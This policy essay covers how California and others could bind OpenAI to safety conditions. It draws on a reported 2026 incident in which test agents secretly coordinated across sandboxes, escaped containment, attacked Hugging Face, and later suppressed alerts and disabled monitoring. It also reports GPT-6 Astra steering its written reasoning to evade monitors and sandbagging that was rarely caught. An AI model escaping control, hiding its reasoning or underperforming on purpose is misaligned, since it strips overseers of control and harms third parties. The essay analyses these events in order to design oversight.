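OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. A Stanford law professor explained in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that this structure later made it hard to raise money and pay employees in shares. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. After pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

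Bonta had a say because his office supervises charities that hold assets in California. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, he agreed not to object to the restructuring, relying on a list of terms. These are the ones that bear on safety:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Safety decisions | On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests |
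| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and has a contractual right to approve its safety and security actions |
| Power to halt a release | The committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| Independence | The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, and within a year one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board |
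| Meetings | Senior company staff are available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year |
| Reports | The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year |
| Notices | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a change of control or of the company's mission |
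| Disputes | The San Francisco Superior Court resolves them |

Delaware Attorney General Jennings also made most of the same safety terms a condition of her statement of no objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her agreement mattered because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware. The state's Attorney General also represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

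The two officials had some of the leverage that an environmental agency has over a builder who needs a permit. But OpenAI wanted approval for a corporate structure, not a model, so the terms mostly determine who makes safety decisions and don't require any particular filter, test or limit on access.

### Could the state enforce these terms?

Some terms are easy to check. Anyone who knows who sits on the two boards can tell whether a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board. The mission-only rule is much harder to enforce, because it concerns directors' reasons. If the directors approved a weaker cyber filter after customers complained about false alarms, they could say that a more useful model brings the benefits of AI to more people, and a critic would have trouble proving that they were thinking about revenue.

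The committee clearly has the power to halt a release, but no stated circumstances require it to do so, and OpenAI would still comply with this term if the committee never halted one. The committee's approval right might also cover loosening a filter after release, which is plausibly a company action "relating to safety and security." OpenAI must give the Attorney General the contract that creates this right, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it.

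The Attorney General's staff learn about OpenAI's conduct mainly through the regular meetings, for which OpenAI must supply "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission." The memorandum gives them no express right to test a model, inspect records on demand or receive a list of safety incidents. The public learns less, because the annual report must cover progress toward the mission but does not have to describe any safeguard.

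Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, which is a much stronger barrier to change than Anthropic faces when it rewrites its scaling policy. But several changes within the agreement require only advance notice to the Attorney General, not his permission. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit must notify him before it materially changes the committee's authority. When a change requires 21 days' notice, he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the proposal. If he objects, he has to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

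The memorandum sets no fines, but if OpenAI broke a term, the Attorney General could ask the court to order it to comply. OpenAI might reply that some terms only describe the restructuring and are not continuing promises, because the memorandum groups them under the heading "Representations." That argument would be weak for terms like the committee's power, which OpenAI said the committee "has and will continue to have." It would be stronger for the statement that the company's charter contains the mission-only rule, because that statement became true once OpenAI wrote the charter.

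Bonta also made his decision not to object conditional on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information. If it had misled him, he could perhaps challenge the restructuring. But investors have since put money into the new company, and a court would be reluctant to undo the restructuring over a missed meeting or a late report. An agency that can only revoke a whole permit has the same difficulty with small breaches.

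### A review by OpenAI's critics

Eleven months after the agreement, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed parts of the restructuring, compared OpenAI's conduct with the agreement's terms. Lawyers from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, wrote the review. Encode helped bring about SB 53 and had also criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, so the review is an opponent's account.

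The coalition assessed 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant with five and "presumed compliant" with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found possible noncompliance with three, and its verdict on the remaining four was partial, uncertain or too early to give. It did not claim to have proved any breach. The eight presumptions include the committee's contractual approval right and the meetings with the Attorney General. Even well-informed lawyers who wanted to find violations could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping those eight commitments.

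The best evidence that the arrangement works comes from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that he had met no resistance. OpenAI has not said which models were involved or what worried the committee, so it is hard to judge whether these were serious disagreements or short extensions.

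The Not For Private Gain coalition rated the mission-only rule as possibly breached because it considered the Hugging Face attack foreseeable and avoidable. The attack alone is weak evidence of a breach, since a board that cared only about the mission could still have overlooked a badly isolated test environment. The coalition's point about resources is better supported. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive.

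Critics had raised concerns about the overlap between the boards from the beginning. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters in 2025 that the committee needed more independence to work well. By September 2026, Kolter was still the only director who served on just the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had about a month left to appoint another. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the review. It had said earlier that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

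### The attack on Hugging Face

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of models it was still developing. It ran them as agents that could take many steps on their own, inside sandboxes, which are environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research later published reports on what happened. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence of events from these reports and press accounts.

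From 12 May, agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages on an improvised message board. Some OpenAI staff noticed this but did not understand its importance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation and advised that stopping the test "was not required." On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repair also wiped the message board, and the company resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Within days, the agents found another way to communicate.

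Around 700 of roughly 1,200 agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, ran code on the company's servers and copied several private collections of code. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had done it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors, which read the reasoning models write out as they work, did not run on these tests.

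California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. He served an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The same day, a public interest law nonprofit filed its own suit in a California court, arguing that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026).

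### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, and the for-profit company on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on these allegations.

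The first claim depends largely on the allegation that OpenAI's testing did not match its public statements. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight and in secure sandboxes. He alleges that it instead broke its own internal policies and kept testing after it had evidence that its protections could not contain the models. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.

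Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into software repositories, public information websites and foreign government databases, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has publicly called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents," but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

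Some of the alleged failures happened after the attack. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta pointed to OpenAI's own disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The company allegedly answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, the quarterly meetings under the 2025 memorandum had not given the state a clear view of OpenAI's testing. The European Commission can fine a developer for incomplete answers, whereas Bonta included the alleged obstruction in a larger lawsuit.

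OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem all the leading developers had found. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the claim of obstruction.

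Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into outside organizations' systems after the companies accidentally left them without a sandbox. These incidents may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. They are little help against the deception claim, because they have no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately.

### SB 53, the memorandum and the complaint

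On the complaint's title page, Bonta cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provision of California's Civil Code, but he may also rely on SB 53 or the 2025 memorandum. California courts have long interpreted the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices to cover breaches of almost any other law, so the state can base an unfair competition claim on a breach of SB 53 without listing SB 53 as a separate claim. It could also cite the memorandum as evidence of what OpenAI had promised. The case is in the court that the memorandum names for disputes, but a suit against a San Francisco company might well be there even without the memorandum.

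SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but it may not fit this case well. Not For Private Gain reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate "Frontier Governance Framework" to comply with SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. The coalition describes it as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework that applies largely to models deployed outside the company. If that is right, OpenAI could have broken the Preparedness Framework during its tests without breaking the framework that SB 53 enforces.

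The coalition also notes that OpenAI works with outsiders to test its models and safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, but that under the newer document it "may solicit and obtain input." Anthropic has likewise kept its legal duties in a document separate from its better-known policy.

A deception claim avoids this problem because it does not depend on where the misleading statement appeared. A blog post, a system card or an interview could be enough.

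### What deception law can reach

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but not that the company meant to mislead them. This makes specific assurances risky. If OpenAI said that it monitored all its agents in testing, the admission that its monitors did not run on the July tests would be strong evidence against it. If OpenAI said only that monitoring was an important part of its approach, it could reply that the statement was true.

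The law does nothing about a company that gave no assurance. Suppose two developers test equally dangerous models in equally weak sandboxes, so their tests are equally likely to end in a break-in. If only one has published a page about its "secure, constantly supervised" testing, that developer may have deceived the public, but the other has not. The first developer could also remove the legal problem by deleting the page.

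Bonta's nuisance claim could fill part of this gap because it does not depend on what OpenAI said, so a similar claim could be made against a developer that had promised nothing. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing's potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the best-known modern precedent in California, a state appeals court held that paint manufacturers had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. They had to pay into a fund to remove the hazard from older houses. The decision shows that a nuisance claim can target a company's business practices as well as, say, a factory that pollutes its neighbors' air. But the lead paint was still on the walls, where inspectors could find it. In the OpenAI case, the state would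 have to convince a court that the danger from the company's testing is continuing, even though the company says it has improved its safeguards.

Even if the state wins, a judge would decide years later what a safe test environment should have looked like in July 2026. Other developers would learn that they can be liable for careless testing, but not which precautions are enough.

### The orders and penalties California wants

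California wants court orders requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants the company to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

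The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The court could also count misleading statements, which might give a far larger number. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The penalties were $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 communications.

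The court orders probably matter more than the money. If OpenAI ignored an order to monitor its tests, a judge could hold it in contempt or further restrict its testing. California law also sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of such an order, counting each day of a continuing violation separately, but that comes to at most about $2.2 million a year for one continuing violation.

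Such an order would be a fully binding condition, since OpenAI could not drop it by rewriting a policy. But it would probably come only after a trial, unless the judge granted a temporary order first or the two sides settled.

### How a settlement can turn old promises into duties

A settlement is often the faster way to impose detailed duties on a company. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has used consent orders to do this for decades. Its two orders against Facebook show that a consent order can be based on a company's broken promises, and that the monitoring under it can be weak.

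The Commission accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly making it public or sharing it. In December 2009, for example, Facebook changed its site so that some information users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends, became visible to everyone. It had also told users that outside apps could see only the information they needed to work, but the apps could see nearly all of a user's personal data.

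Facebook paid no fine under the order that became final in 2012, but it accepted duties that went well beyond telling the truth. It had to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed, run a comprehensive privacy program, and hire an independent assessor to examine that program every two years for 20 years. Facebook could have stopped promising privacy controls before the order, but the order required it to run the program whether or not it advertised it.

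The order also let the Commission seek penalties for later violations, which it usually cannot do for a company's first deceptive statement. In 2019 it accused Facebook of violating its order, partly by misleading users about how much of their data apps could obtain through their friends. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

The outside assessments had not prevented this. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on many of its users. Facebook had chosen and paid the assessor, which relied heavily on what Facebook's management told it.

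Under the 2019 order, which is also meant to last 20 years, the Commission therefore tightened the checking:

- Facebook must assess and document the privacy risks of each new or changed product before introducing it.
- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and the Commission must approve the assessor.
- The assessor has to rely on its own sampling and testing, not primarily on management's word.
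- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance, with possible civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they considered it too lenient. In 2023 the Commission alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with this order either, and proposed to tighten it. Meta challenged the changes in court. A consent order can therefore be difficult for the authority to strengthen and for the company to get out of.

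OpenAI's 2025 memorandum, like the 2019 order, includes a committee of directors with special responsibility for the risk, but it lacks the order's approved assessor, personal certifications and express penalties. California could ask for these in a settlement, together with duties based on OpenAI's own assurances. For example, OpenAI might agree to three duties that an inspector could check: to run its monitors on every test of a model with strong hacking abilities, to have outsiders try to break out of each new sandbox before it is used, and to report any escape to the state within two days.

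OpenAI would have to agree to such terms, and it has more reason to agree if the state's evidence is strong. A settlement would also bind only OpenAI, so competitors could keep testing under looser rules unless they faced their own cases.

On 30 September 2026, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, Reuters reported that an official had confirmed an industry-wide Federal Trade Commission investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation does not itself require developers to maintain any safeguard. It could lead to consent orders with several of them, or end without any action.

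### Safeguards for models still in testing

A binding condition on a model's release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the alleged failures occurred before release. According to Engadget, the models involved included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. Cyber filters on a public product do not restrict a model running in a laboratory without them.

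Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models. This is legitimate in some tests, because a filter that blocks cyberattacks would prevent researchers from finding out whether the model can carry one out. A rule that every model must always run with its filter on would make these tests useless, and developers could then release a model without knowing it is dangerous.

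A condition for the testing stage would have to cover containment instead. It could require a developer to prove that a sandbox is isolated, monitor the agents, and stop the test if they communicate or connect to the internet without permission. OpenAI had warnings of this kind in May and June, and a stopping rule would have taken the decision to continue away from the staff running the tests. British Columbia took a similar approach to the Coastal GasLink pipeline, where the erosion conditions applied during construction because most of the damage would occur then.

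Monitoring may be the hardest part to specify. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A developer could satisfy a requirement for "continuous monitoring" with an AI monitor that the tested agents had learned to switch off. The condition would therefore need to include a test of the monitor, such as a staged escape attempt it must detect.

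The 2025 memorandum covers this stage in principle, because the Safety and Security Committee oversees the development of models as well as their deployment. If the committee knew about the earlier problems, it could have objected when OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told it.

After the attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and more resources for stopping bad behavior quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. These promises are voluntary for now, but a settlement or court order could make them enforceable against OpenAI. Binding Anthropic, Meta and other developers that test similar models would require a statute or separate cases against them.

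## Turning one model's safeguards into conditions: GPT-6 Astra

A settlement with California could require OpenAI to contain the models it is testing. Once a model is on sale, people also depend on the safeguards in the public product, most of which OpenAI can change on its own. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is useful for working out what binding conditions might look like because OpenAI described the model's safeguards in detail and it was the first model the company rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

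A model can get that rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra needed 29 hours to build a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release.

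### What OpenAI said it would do

Most of the safeguards appear in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published two days before the release. The system card adds detail. They work in layers:

- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests.
- Classifiers scan each conversation, and a second AI system reviews what they flag and can block the answer.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more.
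- Only vetted users in a program called Daybreak can use Astra for advanced security work.
- A monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.
- OpenAI suspends or bans accounts for serious misuse, and encrypts its stored copies of the model.

Three of these would make good conditions: the limit on advanced access, the refusals in the public version, and the monitoring.

The access limit makes a large difference to what users can do. Without Daybreak Blue, the program's tier for defenders, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw can be attacked), compared with 92% with it. OpenAI said a small group of testers would get advanced access first, followed by Daybreak Blue users.

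Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers, so the figure does not measure what the public could get out of the finished product.

The classifiers and other safeguards around the model may matter a great deal. After retrospective testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Astra may need such safeguards too. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, according to the system card, though OpenAI does not say whether its classifiers were on. Results can depend heavily on who designs the test. In OpenAI's own similar test, run without cyber safeguards, Astra never attacked a forbidden target,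 while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs.

The third safeguard is a separate AI system that checks Astra's written reasoning and its actions for signs that the model is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by copying private data. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has added this monitoring to all outside use in which Astra works with tools.

The system card gives a more cautious account of the monitor. OpenAI does not run it on one of its programming interfaces, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation. It also runs alongside Astra, so Astra may do harm before the monitor steps in.

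OpenAI also admits that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as without certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length passages, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control might be able to leave a harmful plan out of its written reasoning. OpenAI promised not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but did not specify the limit.

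### What had changed by late November

Access to OpenAI's advanced cyber models grew quickly. On 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model that it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for work such as penetration testing, and would reach all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks. By the time of the release, OpenAI was saying that "thousands" of security professionals took part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cyber models.

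OpenAI had said from the start that access would widen, so none of this broke a promise. But it had not said how many users the small group would include or how long it would stay small. A condition that named only Astra would not cover GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI says is better at most cyber tasks.

On 29 September OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", a new product in which Astra powers agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. When OpenAI gave a dot a series of related jobs, the agent moderately overstepped its instructions in 8.6% of runs with five jobs between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. The risk a model poses can therefore change when a developer puts it in another product.

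OpenAI recorded the addition of dots in the card's change log, which had six entries by the end of September. None of them records a change to the classifiers, although OpenAI had said it would keep adjusting its safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The log tracks changes to the document, so it does not show whether a filter became looser.

In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the model's refusals after finding a decline in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). In some tests, the new model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. Safeguards can evidently weaken from one model to the next without anyone intending it.

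Other changes strengthened OpenAI's safeguards. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its precautions from training to release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes one of them, a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the software running a model must get permission from the Control Room before each answer. If the Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until it works again. The Control Room covers OpenAI's research but not its customers' conversations.

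### How many tests are enough?

Anyone who writes a condition on refusals has to decide how much testing would prove compliance. Suppose an inspector sends a filter *n* harmful requests and it blocks them all. If the filter really fails at a rate *p*, and the requests are independent of one another, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the inspector needs enough requests that a filter failing 1% of the time would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

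0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The inspector therefore needs 299 requests with no failures. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take 2,995.

A careful developer can also fail the test by bad luck. A filter that fails only 0.1% of the time would let through at least one of 299 requests in about 26% of such tests. The inspector can reduce this risk by deciding in advance to send 473 requests and allow one failure. That gives the same confidence about the 1% limit, and the filter with the 0.1% failure rate would fail the test only about 8% of the time.

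A developer could cheat by repeating the test and reporting only a run that passes. If its filter fails 1% of the time, each run of 299 has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 20 runs passes is about 64%. The developer should therefore have to report every run.

The calculation does not hold when attackers adapt, because they use the result of each attempt to improve the next rather than picking requests at random. Even if every attempt were independent and had only a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If someone finds a jailbreak that works on many different requests, the safeguards' failure rate for anyone who uses it may be close to 100%, whatever the earlier test found.

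OpenAI's tests of dots show how a large sample can mislead. An automated attacker tried to trick a dot with malicious emails, revising each one based on earlier results. It made 2,638 attempts in 100 chains, and none succeeded. Attempts within a chain depend on each other, so the result doesn't justify the conclusion that fewer than about 0.11% of attempts would succeed, as it would if they were all independent. If the chains are independent of each other, the result supports only the claim that fewer than about 3% of such chains would succeed. It is also weak evidence about how a dot would fare against a different attacker.

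The outcome also depends on what the testers can see. Four outside firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI found several new ones in its own searches, which could draw on the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, and then took steps to block them.

Small changes in a test can matter as much. In the AISI exercises, Astra's instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, and 60 of 499 runs included malicious actions. When the instructions more clearly prohibited internet access, 2 of 500 runs did. A developer that could choose the wording could therefore change its model's measured failure rate.

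Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI has to train some of its classifiers separately for each model, and the decline in GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks shows that good results do not automatically carry over from one model to another. An inspector would have to start testing again after every significant update.

A condition should therefore combine a random sample with a search by experts who have a set amount of time and access. The search would show how much effort an attacker needs, though it would not produce a failure rate. Testing laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes a safe withstands experts with tools.

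### Three draft conditions

The draft conditions below are illustrations. No authority has proposed them, OpenAI has not agreed to them, and specialists would need to check the numbers. "The authority" means whichever public body has the power to impose them.

| | Advanced cyber access | Refusals in the public version | Monitoring of reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Only users whose identity and security work OpenAI has verified get reduced refusals, up to a number the authority has approved | With all filters on, Astra gives usable help with at most one of 473 harmful cyber requests, and experts find no widely reusable jailbreak in 500 hours | The monitor covers every product in which Astra uses tools, and stops at least 95% of staged harmful actions within 60 seconds |
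| Monitor | An outside assessor checks 299 randomly chosen accounts each quarter | An outside assessor tests with secret requests before release, before each significant update and every month | Assessors inside the company stage the actions without warning the staff who run the monitor |
| Report | The authority gets a list of errors each quarter, and the public gets the number of users | The authority gets every test run within five days, and the public learns the result and how many harmless requests Astra refused | The authority gets detection rates and gaps in coverage each month, and the public gets a summary |
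| Amendment procedure | OpenAI may remove users at once, but needs consent to raise the limit or relax its checks | OpenAI may redesign the filters if they still pass, but needs consent to lower the standard | OpenAI may switch to another method that passes the same test |
| Remedy | OpenAI suspends wrongly admitted users within a day and admits no new ones until it fixes the cause | OpenAI restores the last version that passed, or limits Astra to verified users, and pays a daily fine until it complies | OpenAI turns off tools in any product that fails, and pays a daily fine until it complies |

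All three would share an emergency rule. OpenAI could change a safeguard immediately to stop an attack or fix a serious fault, but it would have to tell the authority within 24 hours. A change that loosened the safeguard would expire after 14 days unless the authority approved it.

The sampling calculation works best for the first condition, because the accounts already exist and cannot change in response to which ones the inspector picks. If the inspector checks 299 randomly chosen accounts and finds no unverified users, then probably fewer than 1% of all the accounts belong to unverified users. This check would not catch a criminal who stole a verified user's password, which is one reason OpenAI requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security.

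The public version could meet the second condition by refusing nearly everything, so the draft also requires OpenAI to report how many harmless requests Astra refused. An authority could also set a maximum for these refusals. OpenAI's commercial interest is a partial protection against excessive refusals, because customers will complain if the model refuses ordinary programming work.

Under the third condition, testers should include cases in which they tell Astra to hide its reasoning. OpenAI's results suggest that a monitor can pass some of these tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy target, a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught every successful attack, including those in which Astra was trying to hide its intentions. A monitor that saw only the reasoning missed some of the successful attacks.

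No draft could realistically require OpenAI to catch every kind of misbehavior. When OpenAI told Astra to do deliberately poor work on programming tasks and hide it, the first layer of the company's monitoring flagged only 2.1% of cases. Deliberately poor work looks much like an honest mistake, so the draft covers harmful actions and leaves this problem to research.

### What binding conditions would add

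OpenAI approved Astra's release because it judged that the model's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Governments and companies then made their own decisions with those safeguards in mind. A hospital that has never used Astra also depends on them, because someone else could use the model to attack it. The hospital has no contract with OpenAI and cannot negotiate over the safeguards, so a public authority is better placed to insist that OpenAI maintain them.

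Binding conditions could also stop developers from undercutting each other. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covered concerns about Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design that runs a model's calculations through the same layers several times. Safety experts feared that competitors would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning people could not read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, because "even if OpenAI doesn't go further," others might.

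OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's design did not cause its greater control over its written reasoning. Kokotajlo's point about competition holds whether or not OpenAI is right, but it supports binding conditions only if they apply to every developer with a similarly capable model. If the authority imposed them on OpenAI alone, competitors could attract customers by offering fewer interruptions.

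A third benefit is that nobody could quietly remove a safeguard. An assessor who tests the filter every month would notice if it weakened, and OpenAI would have to explain why. Today, an outsider would have to infer the change from the model's answers or wait for OpenAI to mention it.

### Objections and design choices

A condition that requires a specific measure can become outdated. In September, reading a model's reasoning was a reasonable way to catch misbehavior, but if models keep getting better at controlling that reasoning, a duty to read it might soon be of little use. OpenAI is already studying alternatives, such as monitoring a model's internal activity directly. The drafts therefore require an outcome and let OpenAI choose the method. An authority could also make each condition expire after a year unless renewed.

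The authority can bind a developer to an outcome only if someone can measure it. Where no good test exists, as with deliberately poor work, the authority may have to require a method for now or accept that it cannot set a condition yet.

Another objection is that developers will disclose less if their statements can become duties. OpenAI might have left the 91.5% figure out of its announcement if it had expected an authority to turn it into a minimum. The authority can avoid this by basing conditions on a report whose contents it prescribes, and by having an assessor run its own tests. OpenAI already writes an internal Safeguards Report containing details it considers too sensitive to publish. If the conditions came from that report, OpenAI would gain little by making the public card vaguer. A developer might also try to avoid conditions by understating how dangerous a model is, so an outsider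 should check the rating.

Detailed reports may help attackers by showing which requests get through and which products the monitor does not cover. Under the drafts, the details would therefore go to the authority, and the public would see only results and totals. The public would have to trust the authority more, but would still know whether a safeguard had passed its latest test.

Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so an authority that spent six months negotiating conditions for one model might finish after customers had moved to the next. It would do better to attach the conditions to a level of capability, such as OpenAI's Critical rating, and apply them to every later model that reaches it. A developer could still ask for different conditions for a new model, but the old ones would apply in the meantime.

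The restrictions can also hurt defenders. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as serious. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely available models without safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work. An authority should therefore be able to raise the limit on users quickly when OpenAI's checks are working, and should count wrongly refused defenders as a harm caused by the condition.

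Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who advised the White House in 2025, has criticized impact assessments more generally. Several state bills would have required businesses to write them before using AI in decisions like hiring. Ball objected that this would add paperwork to a huge number of ordinary uses, including uses that had harmed nobody, and slow the spread of a valuable technology.

Ball's criticism is convincing for rules that would make thousands of small businesses predict harm in writing. It applies less to the draft conditions, which would cover a handful of models and consist mostly of tests. The companies that make these models already write long documents about their risks. His objection is still a good reason to keep the capability threshold high and not to require a written assessment where a test result would be enough. Even then, outside testing would be harder for a new company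 to afford than for OpenAI.

### When the weights are public

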